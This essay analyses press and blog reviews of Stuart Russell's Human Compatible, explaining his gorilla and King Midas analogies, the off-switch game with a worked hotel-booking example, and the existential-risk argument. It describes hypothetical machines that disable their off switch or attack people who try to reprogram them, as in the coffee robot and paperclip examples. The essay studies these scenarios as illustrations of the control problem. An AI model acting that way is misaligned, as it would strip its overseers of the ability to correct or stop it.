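# How the Press and General Readers Received Stuart Russell's Human Compatible

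## The book, its two analogies and the people who reviewed it

*Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is a book for general readers by Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Viking published it in the United States on 8 October 2019, and Allen Lane published it in Britain the same year. Russell argues that researchers may one day build a superintelligence, a machine that makes better decisions than people across nearly all tasks. He thinks people could permanently lose control of it if researchers build it the way they build AI now. The last third of the book proposes a different way to build it.

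Newspapers, science journals, a church weekly, technology sites and blogs reviewed the book, most of them within six months. ChatGPT was still three years away, and most readers knew AI as voice assistants, Go-playing programs and social media feeds. Russell writes about both that kind of AI and far more powerful AI, so reviewers could focus on either existential risk or present harms. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The present harms include surveillance, biased decisions, manipulation by recommendation systems and job loss. The reviewers' choices are evidence of how much consideration the existential argument received outside the field.

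Russell came to the subject as an insider. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,300 universities use. The first edition, in 1995, closed with an inconclusive section on what would happen if the field succeeded. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* that by 2013 he had decided this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November he tried the idea out on a mostly retired audience at a London art gallery. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including universal death, universal immortality and a visit from aliens, and told them that superintelligent AI would be the biggest. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley to work on the problem.

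### The ten chapters

The first three chapters explain what intelligence is in bacteria, people and machines, and how AI might progress. Chapter 4 covers misuses of AI, including surveillance, autonomous weapons and the loss of work. Chapter 5, "Overly Intelligent AI", contains both of the famous analogies. Russell answers sceptics in chapter 6 and in an article drawn from the book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. In chapters 7 and 8 he lays out his proposal, in chapter 9 he discusses the trouble people make for it by being numerous, inconsistent and sometimes nasty, and in chapter 10 he asks whether the problem is solved. Four appendices explain the technical background. A 2023 reissue added an afterword.

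A reviewer who wrote mainly about existing AI had plenty of the book to draw on. The main text of the Penguin paperback runs to 256 pages, of which the chapter on misuse takes up 29 and the chapter on overly intelligent AI takes up 13.

Russell also had more than one kind of reader in mind. On publication day he told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that he wanted AI researchers to abandon their current approach, because it would fail as machines grew more intelligent. He wanted the general public to understand what AI is and to see that this approach was already doing damage, for example through social media. A lay reviewer who came away talking about social media had therefore understood one of the points Russell meant for lay readers, but may not have passed on his larger warning.

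### Gorillas and King Midas

Russell had compared people to gorillas before, in a 2016 essay, Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* In the book he calls the comparison the gorilla problem. The argument goes like this:

1. About ten million years ago the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise, by accident, to the lineage that led to humans.
2. Humans became more intelligent than gorillas, and their intelligence gave them power over other species.
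3. Gorillas now survive only as long as humans let them. In the book's words, which *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes, they have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".
4. People are trying to build machines more intelligent than themselves.
5. If they succeed, human survival could come to depend on those machines.

Information Matters reports that Russell asks whether people could keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in such a world. His concern is the machines' power, and it doesn't depend on malice, a particular programming error or any assumption about what the machines would be trying to do. A sceptic can deny that anyone will build such machines, or that intelligence alone brings power. The two cases also differ because people will design the machines, whereas gorillas had no hand in designing humans. Russell would accept this difference, since his whole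 proposal depends on it.

The second analogy relies on what Russell calls the standard model, in which people specify a fixed objective and build a machine that pursues it as well as it can. A navigation program minimises travel time, for example, and a game-playing program maximises its chance of winning. Russell points out that other disciplines use the same scheme. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise expected error and economists maximise utility or profit. He traces the worry about this model to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

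The King Midas problem is the danger that a machine does precisely what someone told it to do, with a result nobody wanted. In the legend, Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold and gets exactly that, including his food and his daughter. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, calls this "a classic case of a badly specified objective" in *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book, Human Compatible*.

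If a machine's objective leaves out something people care about, the machine gives that thing no weight, and any plan that sacrifices it for a slightly better score counts as an improvement. A more capable machine will find more of these plans. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) gives the example of a domestic robot that must cook a high-protein dinner in a house with no meat, and cooks the owner's cat.

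Russell's real-life example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its designers typically tell it to maximise clicks. It can do this by showing users what they like, but according to Russell it can get more clicks by making their political views more extreme, because people with extreme views click more predictably. Nobody asked for this result, and the software he describes is not very intelligent. He presents the episode as an early example of what a cleverer system could do with a wrong objective.

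The two analogies make different claims. The gorilla problem is about what happens to the weaker party when the other is much more intelligent. It would remain even if the machines' objectives were flawless, because people's lives would still depend on the machines' decisions. The King Midas problem arises when an instruction doesn't match what the person giving it wants, which can happen even with a very stupid machine. A reader can therefore accept everything Russell says about Midas, including the example of social media, and still think superintelligence is a fantasy.

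Russell needs both analogies for his claim about existential risk. His later essay *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) presents them as separate steps. He begins with power, arguing that intelligence gives people control over other species, that they mean to build something more intelligent than themselves, and that they will then have to keep control of it forever. He then turns to objectives. Catastrophe, he writes, requires a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly. The machine does not have to become conscious or invent goals of its own. If the machine is weak, a wrong objective causes a nuisance or a scandal and someone can correct it, but people may be unable to correct the objective of a machine that can outmanoeuvre them.

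### The off switch and the three principles

Russell uses the off-switch problem to explain why people might not be able to turn a machine off. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee can't do so if someone has switched it off. Disabling the switch, or stopping anyone who tries to reach it, would therefore help the robot succeed, even though it has no survival instinct or fear of death. The same is true of almost any fixed objective. An off switch alone therefore can't solve the control problem, the question of how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

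Russell's remedy is to drop the fixed objective. He offers three principles, which he addresses to the people who design machines and does not mean as rules to write into the software:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

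"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and "behaviour" includes every choice people make. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) compared the list to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, "but with less naivete".

The second principle matters most, because a machine that is certain of its objective has nothing to learn from a person's objections. An uncertain machine can treat an order as fallible evidence of what the person wants. Russell told Conn that such a robot would have asked Midas whether he meant his wish to include his food, drink and relatives. The machine can also treat a hand reaching for the off switch as evidence of what the person wants.

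*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through a numerical example from the book. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book its owner into an expensive hotel. It doesn't know how much she would like the hotel, and considers every value from −40 to +60 equally likely. Doing nothing is worth 0.

If the robot books at once, the average value is +10, the midpoint of the range. This is better than doing nothing, so a robot with only those two options would book.

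Now suppose the robot proposes the booking and the owner can veto it. She will approve if the booking is worth more than 0 to her. Sixty per cent of the range lies above 0, so she has a 60% chance of approving, and the average value of the bookings she approves is 30. In the other 40% of cases she says no and the result is 0. The average value of asking is therefore 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

The robot's expected score is 18 if it asks and 10 if it goes ahead without asking. The difference of 8 comes from avoiding bad bookings, which have a 40% chance of happening and an average loss of 20. Rejecting the plan represents switching the robot off, so a robot that cares only about its owner's preferences, and is unsure of them, gains by leaving its off switch working. Russell and three Berkeley colleagues proved a general version of this result in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan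 et al., 2016).

The gain from asking shrinks as the robot grows more confident. Neth gives a second case in which the booking is worth between −10 and +90. Acting at once averages 40 and asking averages 40.5, so asking adds half a point. Like the coffee robot, a robot that was certain the plan was good would gain nothing by asking.

The result also rests on assumptions that a lay reader could easily miss. The owner must know what she wants and answer accordingly, the robot must understand her correctly, and asking must have no drawbacks of its own. Neth shows how much the result depends on the robot's trust in her answers. In the more confident case, the robot does better to book without asking if her answers misrepresent what she wants more than about 1.2% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the threshold in the original example is about 30%. Neth adds that a robot built to guard against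 worst cases might sometimes prefer not to learn what its owner wants. Russell's proposal therefore gives a machine a reason to accept the off switch under stated conditions, but doesn't guarantee that it will, so a reviewer could find the danger convincing and still have serious doubts about the solution.

### The reviewers

The Times, the Financial Times, the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal reviewed the book, and the New York Times ran an opinion essay attacking its central fear. Kirkus Reviews and Library Journal covered it for booksellers and librarians. *Nature* published its review six days before the American publication date. Dihal (2020) reviewed the book for physicists in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, and Vernon reviewed it for an Anglican weekly. Online reviews included TechTalks' *Human Compatible* (2020) and *Book Review* (2020) on the blog Slate Star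 Codex. Hemphill's review, also titled *Human Compatible*, introduced the book to readers new to AI. Times Higher Education, the Spectator and the Literary Review also reviewed it.

A dagger marks a review known only from quotations or reports in another source. The Spectator and Literary Review entries come from the paperback's cover, where a publisher prints the most favourable line it can find.

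| Date | Publication | Reviewer | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2019 | Nature † | David Leslie | Ethics fellow, Alan Turing Institute |
| 6 October 2019 | The Times † | James McConnachie | Writer and critic |
| 18 October 2019 | Financial Times † | Richard Waters | Technology journalist |
| 24 October 2019 | The Guardian † | Ian Sample | Science journalist |
| 31 October 2019 | New York Times (opinion essay) † | Melanie Mitchell | Computer scientist |
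| 19 November 2019 | Wall Street Journal † | Matthew Hutson | Science journalist |
| 29 November 2019 | Church Times | Vernon | Psychotherapist and writer |
| 2019 | Kirkus Reviews † | Unsigned | – |
| 2019 | Library Journal † | Jim Hahn | Librarian |
| 30 January 2020 | Slate Star Codex (*Book Review*) | Scott Alexander (pen name) | Psychiatrist |
| 1 February 2020 | Physics Today | Dihal | Researcher on AI in stories and culture |
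| 16 March 2020 | TechTalks | – | – |
| – | Spectator † | Steven Poole | Journalist and author |
| – | Literary Review † | John Naughton | Journalist and academic |
| – | Journal review | Hemphill | Business-school professor |
| – | Times Higher Education | – | – |

Mitchell was the only AI researcher among the reviewers named here, and she disputed the book's main fear. The others were mostly journalists and scholars from neighbouring fields. They had to judge from outside the field whether superintelligence was possible and whether Russell's remedy would work, and some of them may well have relied on his reputation.

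### Four questions for each review

Praise does not reliably show whether a reviewer took the existential risk seriously, because a critic can call a book witty and important without saying whether its thesis is true. Four narrower questions help to determine this.

A review counts as stating the existential-risk claim if it tells readers that Russell thinks machines could end human life or permanently take control from people. A general remark about the dangers of AI is too vague to count, because it could just as well refer to biased hiring software.

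**Does the reviewer assess the claim?** A reviewer must give a reason for or against the claim, and admiring Russell's prose or credentials doesn't count. Leslie, who argued against the claim in *Nature*, took it more seriously than a reviewer who only offers compliments.

Reviewers can accept Russell's claim to different degrees. Agreeing that disaster is possible and deserves research now is a weaker position than agreeing that it is likely under the standard model. Russell himself argues for preparation without giving a firm date. Some reviewers accept the claim without having assessed it, so whether a reviewer assesses the claim and whether they accept it need separate answers.

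The crudest of the four measures is which worry a review ends on. Its last paragraph may be about superintelligence, present harms, or a third concern, such as people growing dependent on machines. The measure is crude because reviewers like to finish on something topical, and editors short of space often cut from the bottom.

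## Newspaper verdicts and book-trade notices in autumn 2019

Four large newspapers reviewed *Human Compatible* between 6 October and 19 November 2019. All four reviewers found something to praise, and Ian Sample of the Guardian called it "the most important book on AI this year". The following account of these reviews is second-hand, based on their headlines and on short phrases that the publisher and other writers picked out.

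### Praise for the argument and praise for the jokes

Sample found the book "convincing" as well as "wry and witty". Richard Waters of the Financial Times admired its "bracing intellectual rigour" and its "laconic style and dry humour". Matthew Hutson wrote in the Wall Street Journal that it "goes deep while sparkling with dry witticisms".

"Convincing" is some evidence of this, but less than it seems, because the word could apply to Russell's account of the danger, to his remedy or to both. "Rigour" is weaker evidence, since a rigorous argument can start from a false premise.

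James McConnachie's review in the Times was the most mixed of the four. He thought the book was "not quite the popular book that AI urgently needs", and found the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy. He still found it "fascinating and significant". The word "urgently" suggests that he thought the subject mattered, but he could have been thinking of superintelligence, present harms or both.

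The headlines are more direct. The Financial Times ran "can we keep control over a superintelligence?", and the Times promised "an AI expert's chilling warning". Editors usually write headlines, so these are better evidence of what the papers expected to interest readers than of what Waters and McConnachie believed.

Only Sample gave much sense of his own view of the danger, in a few lines for the Guardian's books of the year. He told readers about the existential risk, describing a book about "the potential end of civilization" and a flaw in AI that "could spell disaster if left unfixed". But he attributed the belief in this flaw to Russell, with the phrase "what he believes to be". Together with "convincing", the passage suggests that Sample leaned towards accepting the claim, but it doesn't show how far.

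### What the publisher kept

The British paperback came out on 30 April 2020, according to *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK* (2020), an announcement from CHAI, Russell's research centre. The opening pages of the 2023 printing carry fourteen endorsements, five from reviewers in the press and nine from scientists, authors and people in technology.

Of the five press quotations, only Sample's mentions a danger. The other four praise the book's clarity, scholarship, rigour or wit. The scientists are much blunter about the danger. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, writes that the book made him "a convert to Russell's concerns" about controlling superintelligent machines. Yoshua Bengio, who also won the award, describes increasingly intelligent machines that do "what we ask but not what we really intend". The publisher seems to have used the experts' quotations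 to show that the danger is serious, and the newspapers' to show that the book is worth reading.

Press reviewers did discuss the danger of AI. The paperback quotes Steven Poole of the Spectator calling the book "brilliantly clear and fascinating". In *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, Poole (2019) applied those words to Russell's history of computing and his account of how hard true AI will be to build. Much of the rest of the review is about the risk.

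Poole was sceptical at first. The best AI of the day, he wrote, was still a matter of beating people at chess or matching them at reading some medical scans, and much of what companies called AI still depended on hidden human labour. But he gave reasons to take the threat seriously. An asteroid strike is also unlikely, he argued, but it could cause extinction. People who call a technology impossible have usually been wrong, and Russell himself guessed that real AI might arrive in around 80 years. Poole illustrated the danger with the well-known example of a machine told to make paperclips but not when to stop. It turns every available atom on Earth, including those in people, into paperclips and disables its off switch so that it can carry on.

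Poole finished with an AI researcher who had told the science writer Tom Chivers that the idea of an intelligent thing destroying the world was silly and didn't fit what "intelligence" means. Poole replied by pointing to what humans, the only available example, are doing to the world. This is a good answer to someone who thinks intelligence is harmless by definition, but it doesn't show that anyone will build a superintelligence. The asteroid comparison gives a reason to worry about a small probability but no evidence of how small it is. Still, Poole stated the existential-risk claim, gave reasons for it and accepted it as a possibility worth taking seriously.

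He described the remedy less precisely, as not giving machines goals at all, though he admitted he was simplifying. Russell proposes giving up only fixed goals.

The paperback's quotation from John Naughton's notice in the Literary Review, which praises Russell as "an assiduous and conscientious scholar", also leaves out the risk. But the notice, *Computer Says Go*, opened with the consequences of building superintelligent machines, which Naughton called the biggest question about AI. He placed such machines among the four existential risks that the astronomer Martin Rees and his colleagues study at Cambridge. He also quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

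Two of the four press quotations that leave out the danger come from reviews that discussed it. Waters and Hutson may well have discussed it too.

The sales copy for the 2023 reissue, which CHAI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023) reproduces, cuts the reviews further. It reduces McConnachie's verdict to "Fascinating and significant" and omits both complaints. It credits the quotation to the Sunday Times, the Times's sister paper, probably correctly, since 6 October 2019 was a Sunday. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had originally praised the book for explaining how superintelligence "threatens human control", but the new copy keeps only his remark that it was the most important book he had read in quite some time. The publisher's description still prominently warns buyers that creating superior intelligence could be the last event in human history.

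### Kirkus and Library Journal

Kirkus and Library Journal each gave the book a single paragraph and a verdict. Both notices are favourable, but they describe rather different books.

The unsigned reviewer for Kirkus begins with Russell's warning that success in AI "might be the undoing of the human race". The reviewer mentions misuse briefly, in brackets, citing automated blackmail and autonomous weapons. The reviewer gives more space to the remedy, and quotes Russell's description of machines that ask permission, do trial runs and accept correction. The review ends by calling the book "a strong case for planning for the day when machines can outsmart us".

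In his Library Journal notice, the librarian Jim Hahn relates the book to the perils of "contemporary" AI. He calls the chapter on misuse the "keystone" and describes autonomous weapons, digital surveillance and the automation of work as "harbingers" of a possible world in which superintelligence comes into conflict with humankind.

| Question | Kirkus | Library Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer state the existential-risk claim? | Yes | Partly, as a "conflict" between people and machines |
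| Does the reviewer assess it? | No | No |
| Does the reviewer accept it? | Accepts that people should plan for it | Gives no clear verdict |
| Which worry comes last? | Machines that outsmart people | Misuse of AI |

The Kirkus reviewer accepts a fairly modest version of Russell's thesis, that planning for a danger is sensible even if the danger is unlikely. The phrase "the day when" does assume that such machines will arrive, and the reviewer gives no reason for thinking so beyond Russell's authority. The reviewer also offers reassurance about timing, quoting Russell's view that a team of leading experts with unlimited resources would fail to build a human-level system now.

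Hahn's reading fits the book less well. The chapter on misuse is a small part of it, and Russell writes in the preface that AI matters "because it is the dominant technology of the future", and explicitly not because it is already spreading. He also says that the part of the book containing that chapter concentrates on control, meaning "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us".

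The word "harbingers" is also a problem, because a government that watches its citizens with cameras, or an army with autonomous weapons, has machines that do what it wants. These uses may be terrible, but the fault is in the owner's purpose, and better control over the machines would not help the victims. Russell's own example of an early warning is social media software, which he thinks had effects its designers never wanted.

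De Quetteville got this connection right in a short space in *Will AI rule the world?*, an interview with Russell for the Daily Telegraph. He relayed Russell's account of how that software feeds extremism, then quoted him: "Imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do." The passage shows how a present failure could grow into a much larger one, whereas Hahn wrote only that bad things are happening now and that worse may follow.

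The word "conflict" also suggests two hostile sides, but Russell's coffee-fetching robot is not hostile when it resists being switched off, and his gorillas are in danger without being at war with anyone. De Quetteville made a similar slip when he called superintelligent machines potentially "the most powerful adversary" humanity had ever faced.

In his best-known phrase, Hahn calls the book "the right guide at the right time". He recommends it to technology enthusiasts who want to learn what makes AI valuable and examine its misuse. The recommendation doesn't mention superintelligence, though the phrase sounds like an endorsement of Russell's warning when quoted alone.

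### A business prize

The sales copy also promotes the book as longlisted for the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award. The Financial Times published the longlist on 11 August 2019, almost two months before the book went on sale, so the judges chose the book before any of these newspaper reviews appeared.

The Bookseller (2019) listed all sixteen titles. Andrew Hill, the paper's management editor, said the problem of handling fast-moving technological change loomed over the list. The Bookseller's one-line description of Russell's book mentions rethinking AI "so that machines conform to our goals", but not what Russell thinks could happen if they don't.

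Russell did not reach the shortlist of six (McKinsey, *For your reading list*, 2019). The shortlist included two books about the present harms of data: Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, on companies that use technology to predict and control behaviour, and Caroline Criado Perez's *Invisible Women*, on data that ignores half the population. Criado Perez won the £30,000 prize on 3 December (McKinsey, *"Invisible Women" wins the 2019 Business Book of the Year Award*, 2019).

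The prize rewards insight into modern business issues, which puts a book about machines that nobody has built at a disadvantage, whatever the judges think of its argument. Their choice therefore doesn't necessarily show that they cared more about present harms than speculative ones. The rest of the shortlist included a history of Koch Industries and a book in praise of generalists.

### The other AI book that October

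Hutson's review in the Wall Street Journal was headlined "'Human Compatible' and 'Artificial Intelligence'". The second book is almost certainly Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, which came out on 15 October, a week after Russell's. Mitchell argues that people overestimate AI and that superintelligence is far off, and she made a similar case in her New York Times essay.

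Book-trade reviewers also liked her book. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (2019) called it "mostly a surprisingly lucid introduction", and Hahn praised its history of the field in Library Journal. The two publications each recommended both a book that warns of superintelligence and one that doubts it is coming. Their praise helps readers decide what to buy, but it is poor evidence of which author the reviewers believed.

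On 25 October, the day after Sample's review, The Christian Science Monitor presented the sceptical view on its own in *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, Barbara Spindel's review of Mitchell's book. Spindel began with a student who thought he had trained a program to recognise photographs of animals. The program had actually learned to detect blurred backgrounds, because photographers tend to focus on the animal.

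To Mitchell, the story shows how little machines understand. It could also support Russell's argument, since the program did well on the measure its trainer gave it but still didn't do what he wanted. The two differ over what happens as machines improve. Mitchell thinks they can't reach human levels of performance without a good deal of common sense, much of it unconscious. Russell worries that a machine could become very capable and still pursue the wrong goal.

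Mitchell and Russell are closer on timing than the headlines suggest. Spindel told readers that they would "not soon have to bow down to our computer overlords", but Russell had not said that they would. He told de Quetteville that "at least half a dozen significant steps" remained, though these could come overnight and some serious researchers thought it would take only five years. Mitchell's evidence that machines were still clumsy in 2019 is therefore a good reply to people who expected superintelligence soon, but a weaker one to Russell, who wants the safety work done early because nobody knows the date.

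The papers gave conflicting accounts even of existing technology. Spindel reported Mitchell's prediction that AI would not master speech recognition until machines understood what speakers were saying. De Quetteville wrote that researchers had already mastered it, and treated this as proof of how suddenly AI advances. They may have used different standards, since a phone can obey a spoken command without understanding a conversation.

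Spindel's review in the Monitor also covered present harms, relaying Mitchell's worries about hackers fooling self-driving cars and about facial recognition that makes more mistakes with people of colour. She ended on a longer-term question, whether computers should be given the common sense they lack. Mitchell hopes to do this, but Spindel took common sense to be the missing piece of a superintelligent machine and doubted that everyone would think adding it a good idea.

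## How reviewers used the gorilla and King Midas problems

Russell's two analogies reached readers far outside newspapers and the book trade, though often in altered form. John Thornhill discussed the book in a Financial Times column that the NZ Herald reprinted. John Gilbey, a computer science teacher at Aberystwyth University, reviewed it for Times Higher Education. AI and Faith, a group concerned with religion and AI, published a review by a Christian writer. Group Captain Emma Keith recommended the book to military readers in the Royal Air Force's *Air and Space Power Review*, and the bookseller Porchlight reviewed it for its customers. Three bloggers also wrote about it. The economist Robin Hanson criticised it in *Russell’s Human Compatible* on Overcoming Bias, and an amateur student of AI risk assessed it in Bayesian Investor's *Human Compatible* (2020). Lovelace (2021) wrote *Human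 compatible book review* as a data scientist who works on transport planning.

In the table below, "named" means the reviewer mentions gorillas or Midas. A paraphrase of the gorilla problem must compare machines with a rival species or with humanity's own rise to power, because a general remark about losing control could have another source. A paraphrase of the King Midas problem must say that a machine could do harm by pursuing the objective people gave it. "Replaced" means the reviewer makes the point with a different example. The Next Web republished TechTalks' review eleven days later, so the two count as one. Only the opening of Hemphill's review is free to read, on the legal database vLex, which lists neither the journal nor the date.

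| Reviewer | Gorilla problem | King Midas problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hemphill (opening only) | Named and quoted | Not in the opening |
| Bayesian Investor | Named | Named |
| AI and Faith | Absent | Named |
| Thornhill | Absent | Named, but for another point; a robot cooks the cat |
| Alexander | Replaced by chimpanzees | Replaced by paperclips |
| Poole | Paraphrased | Replaced by paperclips |
| TechTalks | Paraphrased | Replaced by recommendation systems |
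| Kirkus | Paraphrased | Absent |
| Gilbey | Paraphrased | Absent |
| Keith | Absent | Replaced by a machine told to save the planet |
| Porchlight | Absent | Replaced by social media algorithms |
| Hanson | Absent | Paraphrased |
| Dihal | Absent | Absent |
| Hahn | Absent | Absent |
| Lovelace | Absent | Absent |
| Vernon | Absent | Absent |

Leaving Hemphill aside, six of the fifteen reviewers use the gorilla argument in some form and nine use the King Midas argument. Only the Bayesian Investor blogger mentions both gorillas and King Midas. The Midas argument was probably more popular because it's easy to illustrate. Readers in 2019 already knew about social media feeds optimized for clicks, but nobody had encountered a machine more intelligent than people.

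Some reviewers passed on the warning without using either analogy. Lovelace wrote that superintelligence leads to humanity's demise in several of Russell's scenarios, and Vernon agreed that machines more intelligent than people should worry us. Keith quoted Russell asking how people can make sure that entities "far more powerful than humans" never have power over them, which is the gorilla problem's conclusion without the comparison that supports it.

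### Gorillas, chimpanzees and people

Hemphill introduces the subject by describing three stages of artificial intelligence. Artificial narrow intelligence does a single task at least as well as a person. Artificial general intelligence reasons and solves problems of all kinds at least as well as people do. Artificial superintelligence ranges from slightly better than people to "trillions of times smarter". He writes that Russell is particularly concerned with the "potentially lethal consequences to humanity" of superintelligence, and he quotes the gorilla passage to explain the threat.

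Hemphill uses the gorilla problem as Russell intended, stating the existential-risk claim and applying the comparison to superintelligence. He also quotes Russell's concession that the gorillas' ancestors produced the human lineage "accidentally, to be sure". This gives his readers the main difference between the two cases, since humans would be creating superintelligence deliberately.

The ladder is less faithful to the book because it treats only the top rung as dangerous. According to AI and Faith's reviewer, Russell thinks that narrow superintelligence already exists, and that partly superintelligent systems will start to raise many of the same problems before general superintelligence arrives. A phrase like "trillions of times smarter" also suggests that intelligence is a single quantity. Russell rejects that idea, and the Bayesian Investor blogger quotes him calling talk of a rising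 "machine IQ" nonsense, since existing AI is poor at applying what it learns in one domain to another.

Alexander accuses Russell of taking the opposite position a hundred pages later, in a reply to Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired. Kelly had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. In a passage that Alexander quotes at length in *Book Review*, Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell adds that this would be "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because people allow it.

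The two positions are compatible. A single IQ score may be a bad description of a machine that plays Go brilliantly and can't make tea, but one party can still control another by being ahead in enough of the abilities that matter. Chimpanzees illustrate this better than gorillas because they outperform humans at something and are still under human control. Alexander uses the ape in a rebuttal, whereas Hemphill uses it as an introduction. Someone who read only Hemphill's review could still think that Kelly had an answer to the comparison.

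Other reviews paraphrase the gorilla problem more loosely. Kirkus quotes Russell on introducing "a second intelligent species onto Earth". Gilbey writes that a badly built intelligence could "out-evolve us", which suggests a contest over many generations, although Russell's argument doesn't depend on reproduction or natural selection. TechTalks' reviewer comes closest to Russell's version by starting from how people used their minds to take control of the world. The reviewer answers "Probably not" to the question of whether people could keep that control alongside far more intelligent machines, given how little attention the control problem was receiving.

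Poole's closing lines in the Spectator also argue from the human record. Chivers's sceptic had said that an intelligent thing would not destroy the world, and Poole told readers to look out of the window. He uses people's own destructive behaviour to show that intelligence and destructiveness can go together. Russell draws on the same evidence in the gorilla problem, but he asks people to imagine themselves as the gorillas, whose future depends on somebody else's decisions even if that somebody is kind. Poole conveys that intelligence can be dangerous, but not that dependence would be a problem in itself.

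### Two asteroids

Poole began by describing the present as the second or third "AI hype-bubble" since the 1960s, and he thought "natural stupidity" posed more obvious threats than AI. He made his asteroid comparison while discussing the other book under review, Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You*, which is about the Rationalists, an internet community that worries about AI. He repeated a sceptic's description of them as a "sex cult", but wrote that even if that were true, people might need to take them seriously, as they should take seriously the chance of another big asteroid hitting the Earth. He then distinguished Russell from "the cultists", and he did not present the asteroid comparison as Russell's reasoning.

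The reasoning uses expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Poole gave no figures, so the probabilities here are only illustrative, applied to a world population of 8 billion.

| Chance of extinction this century | Expected deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 80 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 800,000 |

The calculation supports Poole's point that "unlikely" is a poor reason to ignore a danger. But the answer ranges from fewer deaths than many ordinary hazards cause to one of the worst problems in the world. Astronomers can choose a row for asteroids by studying old craters and surveying the sky, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

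Extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born, and counting them makes the loss much larger. This strengthens Poole's case but also makes the method easier to abuse, because with a large enough loss, almost any extinction scenario would seem worth spending money on, however thin the evidence for it.

Russell also uses an asteroid, but to make a different point. In a passage that both Lovelace and Alexander quote, he imagines that people detect a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. The collision is certain, so people only have to decide when to start work. Russell says that nobody would wait until 2068, because nobody can predict how long a defence will take.

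Work on a defence has to start early enough to be finished before impact. For an impact in 2069, a defence that takes 20 years can be started as late as 2049, but one that takes 60 years should have been started in 2009, a decade before the book came out. Russell guesses that superintelligence is about 80 years away, near the end of the century, but he doesn't know either the date or how long preparation will take. We therefore can't conclude from a distant date alone that it is too soon to worry.

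Russell's main argument has a condition that neither asteroid captures. He asks what will happen if AI researchers achieve what they are trying to achieve. In a sentence that Hanson quotes, he writes that "if we built superintelligent machines with any degree of autonomy" we would soon be unable to control them. The probability of catastrophe then has two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(success) × P(catastrophe, given success)

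Suppose a reader thinks researchers have a 10% chance of succeeding this century, and that success would have a 20% chance of leading to disaster. The overall risk is then 2%, or 160 million expected deaths. A second reader accepts the 20% but gives researchers only a 1% chance of success, which makes the risk 0.2%, or 16 million expected deaths. They agree about Russell's argument and disagree only about the speed of AI research.

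Poole's "unlikely" combines two separate questions: how likely superintelligent AI is to be built, and how likely it is to cause disaster if it is. His jokes about hype and hidden human labour are reasons to lower the first probability, while his paperclip machine is a reason to raise the second. Russell's remedy addresses only the second. He rejects a ban on AI research, partly because, as TechTalks reports, nobody knows in advance which ideas and equations to ban. Asteroids also differ from AI because nobody is steering one towards the Earth, while AI researchers are working to make superintelligent AI more likely. AI and Faith and Porchlight both treated the danger as conditional on that work succeeding, by starting from Russell's own question, "What if we succeed?"

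Hanson thinks that Russell's asteroid comparison assumes too much. An astronomer who predicts an impact in 2069 knows what is coming and roughly what it will do. With AI, Hanson writes, people are hearing only that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with them in some way at some future time. He compares this to a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, when the sensible course would have been to gather general resources and wait. He also objects to the scale of Russell's proposal. Russell approvingly quotes a line about getting "a couple of bright people" to start on the problem, but his proposal would have a whole field abandon its standard way of building machines.

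The complaint about price is strong, because an expected-loss argument that justifies paying a few salaries doesn't automatically justify rebuilding an industry. The comparison with worrying about nuclear weapons in 1500 is weaker, because nobody then knew enough physics to do anything useful about them. The off-switch result, by contrast, applies to any machine that is unsure what its owner wants, whatever its hardware. The value of starting early depends on how much of that theory will carry over to the machines people eventually build.

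### What the paperclips change

Alexander credits the paperclip example to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two earlier writers on AI risk. Someone orders a machine to make paperclips, and the machine becomes powerful enough to do whatever produces the most of them. In Alexander's version, it bulldozes forests for mines, makes the paperclips uselessly tiny to raise the count, and attacks people who try to change its programming. In Poole's version, the owner forgot to say when to stop.

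The paperclip machine combines the dangers in Russell's two analogies, because it has both a wrong objective and the power to stop anyone from correcting it. Midas gets a terrible result from a badly chosen wish, but his golden touch doesn't plan or defend itself, and in Ovid's version a god lets him wash it off in a river. The gorillas face a more powerful species, but nobody gave that species a mistaken instruction. Poole could therefore explain the whole danger in one paragraph without using either analogy.

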